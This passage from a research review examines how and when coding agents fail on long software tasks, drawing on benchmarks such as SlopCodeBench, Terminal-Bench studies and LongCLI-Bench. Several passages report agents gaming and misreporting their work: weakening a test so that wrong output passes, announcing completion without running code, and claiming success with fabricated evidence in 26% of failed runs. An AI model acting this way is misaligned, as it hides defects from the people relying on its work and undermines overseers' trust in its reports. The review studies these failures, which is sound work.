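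Albayaydh and colleagues describe a similar decline in coding agents, which reread files and repeat failed tool calls as conversations get longer. Qiu and colleagues found this behaviour in their logs, especially after about 12 turns. But the score that declined was for "efficiency", which combines estimates of the code's speed and memory use with measures of which files the agent read. Their "comprehension" score hardly changed between 10,000-token projects and million-token ones, and several models scored slightly higher on the largest projects. Neither score measures whether the finished program passes its tests, so we can't tell from the study whether long conversations made agents fail more often.

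The rereading is also hard to interpret, because Qiu and colleagues' harness shortened files that the agent had not opened recently and restored the full text when the agent reopened them. An agent that reopened a file may have been sensibly recovering the missing text. Repeating a failed call with almost the same arguments is a clearer sign of trouble.

*LexiHorizon* (2026) tested removing old tool results from an agent's context while keeping the record of its reasoning and actions. Search agents that kept only recent results in full averaged 54.9 tool calls per task instead of 29.5, and they earned higher rewards as training progressed. The 95th percentile of context length fell from about 121,000 tokens to 28,000. This fits the idea that stale results had been interfering with the search, but the shorter prompt could also have helped by reducing context rot.

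### What a larger window can fix

A larger window can hold text that would otherwise be missing and postpones compaction. In the migration example, the agent adds about 2,550 tokens per step, so it would fill a 200,000-token window after about 65 steps and a million-token window after nearly 380. The extra room should help most with information the agent would not think to look up again, such as a remark from the user or the reason for abandoning a fix.

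*EdgeBench* (2026) measured the benefit of a larger window by running Claude Opus 4.8 with both window sizes on 42 tasks for up to 12 hours. Both versions used the same harness and could keep notes in files. The version with the million-token window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after 12. The gap narrowed slightly, but it should have widened if compaction losses kept building up.

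Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. Millions of tokens would not fit in any of the windows described here, so a run of that length must drop or summarise some text. If the claim is right, it is at least partial evidence that newer models cope better with losing their history.

A larger context window does not address context rot or distraction, and it may make both worse by letting more old text accumulate. It also cannot fix failures that occur long before the window is full. In Belcak and colleagues' full-history runs on Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.5 never used more than 130,000 of its 200,000 tokens, yet it failed 53% of the tasks. GPT 5.6 Sol, with a window of more than a million tokens, never used more than 173,000 on either coding benchmark in the table, but it still failed about 16% of the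 tasks on SWE-bench Verified and 12% on Terminal-Bench.

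## Do agents lose track of how a whole program fits together?

Coding agents often extend a program as if they did not know how its parts fit together. They write functions that already exist, add conditions to functions that are already too complicated, and break features that used to work. Ignorance explains only some of this, because models write much tidier code when told to, even with no extra information about the program. Untidy code builds up as a program grows, but researchers have found little sign that it makes agents fail their next task.

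### What an agent would have to know

A program's architecture is the arrangement of its parts and the reasons for that arrangement. A programmer who understands it knows which parts depend on each other, and therefore what else a change will affect. They also know which functions already exist and where, and which rules must always hold, such as that an order's total never changes after the customer has paid. The reasons for a design are often the hardest to recover, because code seldom shows what its writers rejected. A shop might put its confirmation emails in a queue because sending them directly once froze the checkout page. If an agent removes the queue to simplify the code, every test may pass, but the checkout page will freeze again on the next busy day.

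An agent may ignore a program's architecture because it never learned it. For example, it might edit the file named in a bug report without opening the files that depend on it. It may also have learned the architecture and then lost that information, as can happen when the harness replaces the files it has read with a short summary. Or it may have understood the architecture but taken a quicker shortcut. All three can produce the same code, so you can only tell them apart from the record of the run. A written guide to the codebase might help an agent that never looked, but it would do little for one that looked and took the shortcut.

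### One pricing rule in two places

Suppose an online shop takes 10% off orders of $100 or more, and a function in the checkout code applies the rule. The owner asks an agent for a new page where customers can get a quote before they order. The agent writes the rule again in the quote code instead of calling the existing function. Both copies are correct, and in the tests, orders of $50 and $200 come to $50 and $180 on both pages.

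Months later, the owner raises the threshold to $150. An agent finds the rule in the checkout code, changes 100 to 150, adds a test showing that a $120 order gets no discount at checkout, and runs the whole test suite. Every test passes, because orders of $50 and $200 still cost the same on both pages. But a customer with $120 of goods is now quoted $108 and billed $120.

The later change broke the program, but the earlier copy had made that likely. If the agent that built the quote page never opened the checkout code, it never knew how the two parts fit together. If it read the rule at step 5 and compaction removed it before step 60, it lost track of how they fit. If it wrote in a message that the checkout already had such a rule but a separate one would be quicker, it duplicated the rule knowingly. In all three cases, a benchmark that ended after the quote page would count the work as a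 complete success.

### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents' earlier decisions affect their later work. It has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch to meet a specification. At each later one, it receives a new specification along with its code from the previous checkpoint.

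In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to search Python files for exact text or simple patterns. The second must also handle JavaScript and C++. The third adds searches based on the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rewrite much of it for the second and again for the fifth, while one that puts each language behind a common interface can mostly add to its existing code.

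The specifications describe only the program's external behavior and leave the design to the agent, which never sees the tests. Each checkpoint starts a new conversation, so the agent has to work out the design from the code every time. The results therefore can't show whether agents lose track of how a program fits together during a single long run.

A checkpoint counts as strictly solved if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. It counts as solved in isolation if the program passes all the new tests, and as core-solved if it passes the tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows. In the May 2026 version of the study, none of the 15 models strictly solved every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, strictly solved 14.8% of checkpoints, solved 28.1% in isolation and core-solved 66.8%. So at almost 39% of checkpoints, its program did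 what the specification plainly asked for but failed on something less obvious.

Results got worse as the programs grew. The table includes cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a function, or roughly its number of decisions plus one.

| Average | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Core-solved | 64.6% | 35.5% |
| Solved in isolation (approximate) | 26% | 7% |
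| Pass rate on tests of error handling | 80.1% | 62.2% |
| Pass rate on detailed hidden tests | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| Functions with a complexity of at least 10 | 3.6 | 23.7 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | 27.5 | 69.0 |

The average cost of a checkpoint also rose 2.2-fold. These results don't prove that the early design caused the later failures, because the later specifications may be harder and, unlike in *ChainSWE*, agents never attempt them from clean code. When an agent crashes partway through a problem, its remaining checkpoints count as failures, which makes the decline look somewhat steeper.

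### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also score the code itself. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. To calculate it, they give each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. A function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 12 and four functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 3. The large function has a mass of 12 × 10 = 120 and the small ones have 3 × 5 = 15 each, for a total of 180, so erosion is 120/180, or 0.67. If a programmer splits the large function into pieces with a complexity of 10 or less, erosion drops to zero, even if the program as a whole is no simpler.

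Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate the structure of other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once.

Neither score directly measures whether an agent understood the architecture. The second copy of the pricing rule is one short condition, so it would hardly change either number. High verbosity can also reflect how a project organises its files. The widely used machine-learning library transformers has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the average for agents, because it contains a separate implementation for each family of models.

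Erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77% of cases, and verbosity in 75.5%. In a problem called forge, where the agent builds a command-line tool for managing resources, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. Its mass therefore grew about 18-fold. The first version read command-line options with Python's standard module, but the last used a handwritten loop with a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options. Ignorance of the architecture is a poor explanation here, because an agent can notice seven near-copies of the same code in one function without understanding the whole program.

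For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues scored 473 Python projects written mostly by people. These averaged 0.19 for verbosity and 0.34 for erosion, while agents' programs averaged 0.44 and 0.68. Popularity made little difference to erosion, which averaged 0.33 in hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 in projects with more than 10,000. So the human code doesn't look tidier merely because the sample includes polished, well-known libraries.

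Agents' code also got worse about five to seven times faster than people's, measured per checkpoint for agents and per sampled commit (a saved set of changes) for people. This part of the comparison is weaker because a checkpoint adds a batch of new features, while a commit may correct a single line, and because the human programmers weren't building the same 36 programs. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects.

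### What happens when the prompt asks for better code

The ordinary prompt in SlopCodeBench tells the agent only to implement the specification. Orlanski and colleagues also tried two other prompts. The "anti-slop" prompt lists habits to avoid, such as huge functions, deep nesting and needless wrappers. The other tells the agent to plan before writing code.

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. The prompt contained no facts about the program, so GPT-5.5 could evidently already write better-structured code when instructed to. A lot of the messy code therefore seems to come from agents not using abilities they already have.

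Training is one possible reason. In PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?*, Dex Horthy, who runs the developer-tools company HumanLayer, argues that reinforcement learning rewards a coding model for passing tests and never penalises it for making the code harder to maintain. The prompt result is consistent with this argument but does not prove it, because the study did not vary how the models were trained.

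The prompts made the code cleaner at first, but it then got worse at about the same rate as without them in every configuration except GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt. The cleaner code did not pass more tests. GPT-5.5's strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2% with the anti-slop prompt and to 8.2% with the planning prompt. Averaged over three models, the drops were 2.4 and 3.6 percentage points, and the prompts raised costs by 12%.

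### Newer models on the same test

The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* included results for newer models by late November 2026. Some appear below, with GPT-5.5 for comparison. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before acting.

| Model and effort setting | Strict | In isolation | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
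| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 25.5% | 67.9% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

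GPT-6 Astra's code is less verbose than the average human project, though the comparison is rough because the list of wasteful patterns has changed since the May study. Its erosion is still well above the human average. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote much tidier code but solved slightly fewer checkpoints.

The strict score hardly moved in a year when METR's time horizon was doubling every few months. GPT-5.5 solved 29 of the 196 checkpoints and GPT-6 Astra solved 32. Perhaps SlopCodeBench tests a skill that has barely improved, but strict scoring also magnifies small mistakes, because one edge case missed at the first checkpoint counts against every later one until the agent happens to fix it. Some hidden tests may also check behaviour that a specification leaves open, and better design would not help an agent pass those, though Orlanski and colleagues reviewed each problem to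 confirm that an agent could in principle solve it and that the tests matched the specification.

### Does messy code make agents fail?

In the SlopCodeBench study, programs with high erosion did not fail more often at the next checkpoint, which suggests that disorder in the code didn't cause the failures. An appendix reports a correlation of −0.018 between erosion and the next pass rate, which is practically zero. Program length was a better predictor, though still a weak one (−0.212). Length was also much more strongly correlated with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.502) than erosion was (0.167).

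The leaderboard supports the same conclusion. GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has the highest erosion of all 34 configurations listed but the second-highest strict score. *Reading the SlopCodeBench Paper* (2026), a commentary on an earlier version of the study, accepts the findings but questions what they measure, because people were already citing them as proof that agents lack design discipline. The scores show that agents write cluttered code, but not yet that the clutter causes their failures.

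These programs had at most eight checkpoints, though, which may be too few for the harm to appear, just as the copied pricing rule did no damage until somebody changed the price.

### Structural rules from the start

A specification can also require a particular architecture. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) measured how this affects whether the program works. Their agents built the server side of a blogging site, with 19 operations such as creating an article or following another user. The structural rules varied, while the required behaviour and the 291 checks that tested it stayed the same.

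At the lowest level, the task specified only a web framework. Higher levels could also require the agent to divide the code into four layers that depend on each other in only one direction, store data in a particular database, and access it through an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that presents database records as objects in the program. The table shows the percentage of behavioural checks passed by the configurations given these rules in the same order.

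| Model and harness | Framework only | Plus layers | Plus database | Plus ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 78.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 88.6 | 92.5 | 66.8 | 58.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 85.4 | 70.9 | 62.9 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.2, mini-SWE-agent | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 |

Across the eight configurations that did reasonably well without extra rules, the pass rate fell by an average of 30 percentage points from the lowest level to the highest. The size of the drop also depended on the harness. GPT-5-mini lost 28 points in mini-SWE-agent and fewer than 14 in OpenHands.

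The decline called "constraint decay" is a difference between tasks with few rules and separate tasks with many. Every rule was in the prompt from the beginning, so the study did not test whether agents gradually forget the rules, as the name suggests. Part of the decline probably has little to do with architecture. A program that uses a real database has more ways to go wrong than one that keeps its articles in memory, and Dente and colleagues traced about 45% of the agents' logic failures to the code that handles data. The layering rule is the purest test of architecture in the table. It lowered GPT-5.2's score by almost 29 points but did not lower MiniMax-M2.5's. Each figure in the table comes from only 12 runs, which may be why GPT-5.2 seems to recover when the ORM is added to its other requirements.

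The differences between frameworks are more suggestive. Agents did well with Flask, where most of a program's behavior is written out in its code, and worse on average with Django and FastAPI, which depend more on conventions. A convention is a rule that applies to the code without appearing in it, so an agent can read every file and still not see it. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may handle these frameworks better.

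### Three long projects

Benchmarks stop after a few changes, but three companies have let agents work on one program for much longer and described the results. The table draws on Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*; Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*; Willison's interview with Lin, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026); and the Agentic AI Foundation's interview with Horthy, *Dex Horthy*.

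| | C compiler | Web browser | HumanLayer's codebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Cursor | HumanLayer |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mainly GPT-5.2 | Not given |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 at the peak | Not given |
| Duration | Two weeks | About a week for the longest run | Three or four months |
| Size | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | 30,000 to 40,000 lines |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | No dollar figure | Not given |
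| Result | Compiles Linux | Displays some real web pages | Abandoned |

Agents can learn enough about a 100,000-line program to keep improving it, even when they start each session with no memory of the others. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had the agents write a compiler, which turns source code into a program that a computer can run. They wrote it from scratch in nearly 2,000 sessions, and each session relied on notes that earlier ones had left in the project. The finished compiler can build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Opus 4.5, the previous model, had been unable to produce a compiler that could handle any large real project.

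Near the end, however, agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini added automatic tests for each change and stricter rules about what agents could submit, but new features and fixes kept breaking existing features as he tried to remove the compiler's last limitations. Agents also duplicated existing functions so often that one agent had the job of merging the duplicates. The breakages could mean that agents lost track of how the program fit together as it grew. But by then there were also more features to break, and the remaining problems were the hardest. One was generating code needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs, which had to be smaller than 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced over 60, so it uses GCC, an established compiler, for that step.

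Lin, an engineer at Cursor, first gave equal status to all the agents building the browser. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a feature from beginning to end. Lin then divided the work between planners, which explore the code and create tasks, and workers, which complete one task each without having to consider the whole project. A judge decides after each cycle whether to continue. The resulting browser, FastRender, can show pages from Wikipedia and CNN, though a little slowly.

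FastRender provides an unusually clear example of an agent knowingly duplicating other agents' work. Other agents were writing a JavaScript engine, the part of a browser that runs the programs inside web pages. According to Lin's interview with Willison, one agent knew this but added an existing engine, QuickJS, so it could continue its own task, and noted that the project should replace it later. A human programmer might well have done the same. JavaScript was still off when Lin demonstrated the browser, because an agent had disabled it while work on the engine continued.

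Neither of Lin's accounts identifies a point at which new work began to break old features. Lin says that new agents can still understand the million lines of code, but also that the system needs periodic fresh starts to counter drift. Requiring every change to compile would have slowed thousands of agents, so Lin let them introduce small errors, which other agents usually fixed within a few commits. Lin reports that the error rate stayed stable. This tolerance for errors may explain why, according to a second-hand report in besthub.dev's *Can AI Agents Really Build a Functional Web Browser?*, none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly. Willison tried the browser himself that month, so the fault can't have been permanent. Fortune (2026) called the project buggy and incomplete, and noted that running swarms of agents for days or weeks is expensive.

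HumanLayer's experiment went worst, although its program was the smallest. For three or four months, the company let agents work with light supervision and deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents could recover. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, they ended up with four processes that communicated through several channels, coordinated by what Horthy calls an "insanely complicated state machine". HumanLayer abandoned the code. Horthy's explanation is that agents imitate what they find in a repository, so each bad pattern makes the next one more likely. In Mastra's *The Software Factory* (2026), Horthy says unread code takes three to six months to rot a codebase. The interview doesn't describe a comparison with clean code, and because HumanLayer chose to leave bad code alone, its result is less typical of what a careful team would get.

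Size evidently doesn't determine when a program becomes unmanageable. The compiler and the browser had detailed public standards to follow, and Carlini could compare the compiler's output with GCC's. A new commercial product has no such standard or existing program to check against, and its requirements change in response to customer requests. The compiler and the browser were also demonstrations, so nobody had to keep them working for customers afterwards.

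These are single cases, all told by companies with something to sell. Anthropic sells the model that wrote the compiler, and Cursor sells a tool for running coding agents. HumanLayer's product helps engineers stay in control of agents, so a story about agents ruining a codebase is good for its business.

### Defects that nobody notices

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, offers another explanation for the apparent success of long unattended runs. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026), he argues that the agents have usually failed without anyone realising. In what he calls "silent failing", an agent makes a mistake, declares the task finished and moves on, and later work builds on the mistake.

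As evidence, Gorman says that Anthropic and Cursor built a compiler and a browser "that didn't work". But the compiler does work by any ordinary standard, since it can build Linux, the database SQLite and the game Doom. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and compared it to a "competent textbook implementation". The compiler cannot fully replace an established one, and the programs it produces run slowly. Gorman's description fits the browser better, though the browser can also display real pages. The failures in both projects were hardly silent, because Carlini and Lin described many of them publicly.

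Gorman also says that mutation testing usually exposes hidden problems in such projects, but the post gives no figures. In mutation testing, a programmer inserts small faults into the code to check whether the tests catch them. This is a good way to find out whether a team would notice a real defect, but it doesn't show that the program has one.

SlopCodeBench offers better support for the argument. An owner who tried only the examples in the specification would have been satisfied with GPT-5.5's programs at about two-thirds of checkpoints, but the programs passed all the new tests at 28% of them. METR's maintainers likewise would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed automated tests. Carlini also warns that passing tests can make unsupervised work look finished when it usually isn't.

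In an earlier post, Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, separates the chance that a step is free of errors from the chance that someone catches an error before it spreads. Written out, with C for the first and P for the second, a step leaves no lasting error with probability

R = C + (1 − C) × P

The agent in the earlier arithmetic, which errs in 1% of its steps and catches nine out of ten errors, has an R of 99.9%. If half of those errors only appear to be caught, because the tests never run the faulty code, R falls to 99.45%. The chance of completing 300 steps without a lasting error then drops from 74% to 19%, though the run looks the same from outside. Gorman expects that catching nearly every error will cost more than it saves, and concludes that people will have to stay involved.

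So defects do go unnoticed, and passing tests overstate what agents achieve. But this doesn't establish Gorman's further claim that nobody will ever get reliable long runs from this kind of technology. Anyone defending that claim would have to explain why Opus 4.6 could compile Linux when Opus 4.5, a few months older, could not.

### Does tidy code still matter?

Some developers think these complaints judge agents' code by a standard meant for human readers. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at the software company StrongDM whose rules forbid humans to write or review code. Agents work from specifications and test scenarios until the program behaves as required. On this view, a 240-line function is a nuisance for a person, but an agent can read it in seconds, and a better model can clean up the code later if it becomes too messy.

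Some evidence suggests that newer models design better. Senior SWE-Bench, another benchmark from Snorkel AI, reports a "tasteful" solve rate, which takes account of design as well as whether the code works. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, July 2026) reported tasteful solve rates of 29.1% for Claude Fable 5 and 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 had the highest basic solve rate in that comparison, 56.8%, but a tasteful solve rate of only 15.9%.

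By the end of the month, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had each produced tasteful solutions to 33 tasks, according to Snorkel AI (2026). Only 13 tasks got a tasteful solution from all three models, while 55 got one from at least one model, so how well an agent designs still depends a lot on the task. Opus 4.8's score had risen to 30.5% although the model hadn't changed, so scores from before and after the update are not comparable. Progress since then has been less obvious, with Claude Fable 5.1 scoring the same 34.7% as Fable 5 in Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*.

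The near-zero correlation between erosion and later failures also suggests that agents can cope with messy code, as does Lin's report that new agents could still work on the browser. But agents have trouble with other agents' designs too. On LibraryDesignBench, which tests how well agents design code libraries for other agents to use, the best score Snorkel AI lists is 48.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5.

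Some faults would matter even if no person ever read the code again. A 240-line function is inconvenient but can still be correct, whereas a program with two conflicting pricing rules will charge a customer the wrong amount. An agent asked to clean up the program later would also have to decide which rule the owner wanted, and it couldn't tell that from either copy.

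## In what ways do coding agents fail, and when in a run does failure begin?

Coding agents most often fail because they act on an unchecked assumption, overlook a requirement or lack technical knowledge. These three causes account for about 70% of the failed runs in the most detailed study so far. In half of those runs, the agent made the decisive error by step 7, usually well before anything visibly went wrong. Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2025.

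Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to include refunds in the monthly sales report without changing the public API. The job could go wrong in any of these ways.

| Failure | Example | Cause or symptom? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The agent subtracts each refund from the month of the original sale instead of the month of the refund | Cause |
| False assumption | It treats refund amounts as dollars, but the database stores cents | Cause |
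| Bad plan | It rewrites the report page before checking whether the database records refunds at all | Cause |
| Forgotten constraint | At step 60, it renames a field in the public API | Cause |
| Missed error message | A database command prints "permission denied", and the agent continues as if it had worked | Cause |
| Repeated action | It runs the same failing command ten times | Symptom |
| Suppressed exception | Its code catches every database error and shows refunds as zero | Symptom |
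| Edit that breaks working code | It changes a shared date function, and invoices now show the wrong month | Symptom |
| Weakened test | A test expects a total of $80, and the agent changes this to the $100 that its code produces | Symptom |
| Premature claim of completion | It announces that the report is finished without having run it | Symptom |

One run can contain several of these failures. An agent that misses the permission error may spend the next 20 steps editing correct report code, then claim success.

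### When the decisive error happens

*Failure as a Process* collected 3,843 runs on Terminal-Bench by seven models in three harnesses. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four with open weights (DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Coder 480B). To make the comparison fair, the study kept only the 89 tasks that all 21 pairings of model and harness had attempted. That left 1,794 usable runs, with more than 63,000 steps in total. Of those runs, 1,184 had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and two people then read the whole record and settled the labels.

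In each failed run, they looked for the decisive error, meaning the mistake that led to the failure. They also marked the point of "lock-in", after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

| Point in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | About 12 |
| First visible sign, if any | About 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder in which the program Git tracks changes. At step 2, it ran a command to move into the repository. The command failed without printing anything, and GPT-5 treated the lack of output as success. It then wrote every page in the wrong folder. No error appeared until step 23, when GPT-5 tried to save the finished site with Git and got a message that it was not in a repository.

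Agents usually had little time to correct a decisive error before lock-in, the point after which the run could no longer recover. The median gap between the error and lock-in was one step, and about 39% of errors locked in immediately. However, 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

"Lock-in" means only that the agent did not recover, though a better agent might have. In the website run, an agent that understood the message at step 23 could presumably have moved the finished pages into the repository.

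Among failed runs, the timing of decisive errors is close to what a constant risk at each step would produce, so the early median also doesn't show that the opening steps are especially dangerous. If agents had a 9.4% chance of making a decisive error at each step, half of these errors would come by step 7 and the average would be at step 10.6. The actual average was 11.9. Decisive errors also look early relative to the end of the run partly because agents kept working long after making them. The study excluded 1,197 runs that crashed or never finished, which may have removed some of the longest.

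Still, an error at step 7 can hardly come from a full context window or from clutter the agent has added to the code over many hours. At least half of the failures on these tasks began before either was likely to matter.

### What causes the decisive error

*Failure as a Process* also assigns each decisive error one cause.

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acts on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
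| Lacks knowledge of the subject, a tool or an API | 24.0% |
| Ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Chooses a reasonable strategy but carries it out badly | 8.8% |
| Meets an outside obstacle | 8.8% |
| Misreads output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Continues despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acts before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed or could have got it with a simple check. The researchers call these errors epistemic. They were the largest group for every combination of model and harness, making up 44% to 80% of failures.

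For example, a Gemini agent had to create a shared folder in a protected location. It tried to use `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This meant only that `sudo` was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. It built the folder somewhere else and carefully set up the access rules there. Its output later listed the folder's owner as root, the administrator account, so the agent had probably never needed `sudo`.

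The researchers conclude that agents fail more often because they misuse information than because they lack ability. But the two causes are hard to separate. An agent that knew Linux better would have understood the message, so the same error could count as a knowledge gap. Knowing which assumptions to check is also an ability, and stronger models may have more of it.

### What agents do after the error

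Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In 28%, the agent mostly ran checks that could no longer change the outcome. In another 24%, it tried to repair the wrong problem, and in 15% it kept repeating the same approach. The misdirected repairs took up 39% of all the steps that agents took after lock-in, more than any other behaviour.

In the remaining 15%, the agent mainly claimed success using made-up evidence. It did this at some point in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in. So fabrication usually hid a failure that had already happened rather than causing it.

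Agents often recover, as they did in 71% of successful runs. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), so the main difference was whether the agent responded to them.

An outside observer would also have missed most of the failures. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of 600 runs and asked whether each had already passed lock-in. When it said yes, it was right 82% of the time, but when it knew only the task's name, it caught just 18.2% of the runs that had passed lock-in. Giving it the task's main requirements raised the detection rate to 28.8%. Detection improved most for failures where the agent ignored a requirement, from 3% to 22%.

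### How far agents get on longer tasks

Terminal-Bench tasks take experts a few hours. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks that take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average, about two working days. The agents had to build programs from scratch, add features, fix bugs or restructure existing code. The projects average more than 15,000 lines.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code tied for the highest pass rate, 16.7%. Feng and colleagues also scored how much of the requested work passed its tests. The table shows the percentage of runs in each score range.

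| Model and harness | Under 30% complete | 30% to under 60% | 60% to under 100% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 38.3 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 41.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, OpenHands | 65.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 11.7 |

According to the paper's abstract, most tasks stall below 30%. That is true for the three open-weight models, but for only one of the six commercial models, GPT-5.2-Codex, with 51.7% of tasks stalling below that level.

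Feng and colleagues interpret the low scores as a sign that agents fail early. But the tests run only after the agent has finished, so a low score shows that little worked in the end and is weaker evidence of when the run went wrong. A program that won't start because of one bad setting can fail every test, even if the agent wrote most of it correctly and made the mistake in its last edit.

A small fault can spoil a large coding job. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.1% on tests of features that already worked, but it broke at least one of those features in about 22% of runs.

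Feng and colleagues read 50 failed runs, mainly from Codex and Claude Code. They found agents rerunning failing commands after superficial changes, editing code when the problem was in the environment, and breaking features while adding new ones. Some agents also forgot earlier constraints in long runs. The researchers rarely found simple coding mistakes.

Bad planning seems to explain many of these failures. When people gave Claude Opus 4.6 a plan without code, its pass rate rose from 16.7% to 58.3%, and its runs took no longer. But repeated attempts with test feedback raised the pass rate to 55.0% without a human plan, so the agent could evidently do much of the work once it learned what was wrong.

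The pass rates are low partly because Feng and colleagues started with more than 1,000 candidate tasks and removed those that Codex could already do well.

### Finding the right code and still failing

A coding agent has to find the relevant code before it can change it. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, measured how often agents go wrong at each step by comparing their actions with the original developers' fixes. It covers 16,758 runs by GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models in three harnesses. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, presents the work as a benchmark on a page also titled *Coherence Collapse*.

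The table shows where GPT-5's failed runs in the SWE-Agent harness went wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python projects, while PolyBench Verified also includes Java, JavaScript and TypeScript.

| Where the run went wrong | SWE-bench Verified | PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Opened too few of the right files | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Opened the files but missed the right functions | 4.3% | 41.3% |
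| Saw the right functions but edited others | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Edited the right functions but wrote a wrong fix | 68.1% | 31.2% |

When GPT-5 failed on SWE-bench Verified, it usually found the right place but wrote the wrong fix. On PolyBench, most of its failures came before it had seen all the code it needed. *LoLBench* (September 2026), a study of 28 agents working on large software systems, also found that locating code was the largest source of failure. It divided each failure among its causes, and the average agent had the equivalent of 30.9 failures in finding code and 25.3 in editing it. The same four models had 12 to 16 more location failures in the Codex harness than in Claude Code.

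Kim and colleagues examined 914 failures in which SWE-Agent had edited the right functions on SWE-bench Verified. In 39.7% of them, the agent abandoned or damaged its own progress, a failure they call "coherence collapse." The more common form, "confused thrashing," made up 29.1% of the 914 failures. In these runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived. In the other 10.6%, the agent wrote something close to the correct fix and later spoiled it.

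One of the spoiled fixes was for a bug in Django's text fields, which applied a length check even when a field had no maximum length. At turn 34, Qwen3-32B made exactly the same fix as Django's developers. Fourteen turns later, it tried to make the fix again and deleted a neighbouring line that the field needed. Kim and colleagues resubmitted the version from turn 34, and it passed every test.

Such clear cases are rare. Only five of the 97 spoiled fixes had matched the developers' fix exactly, and another 25 had come close. Those five are about 0.3% of the SWE-Agent failures that Kim and colleagues classified on this benchmark. Coherence collapse as a whole was also less common in the stronger models than the average suggests, making up 31% to 33% of failures for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

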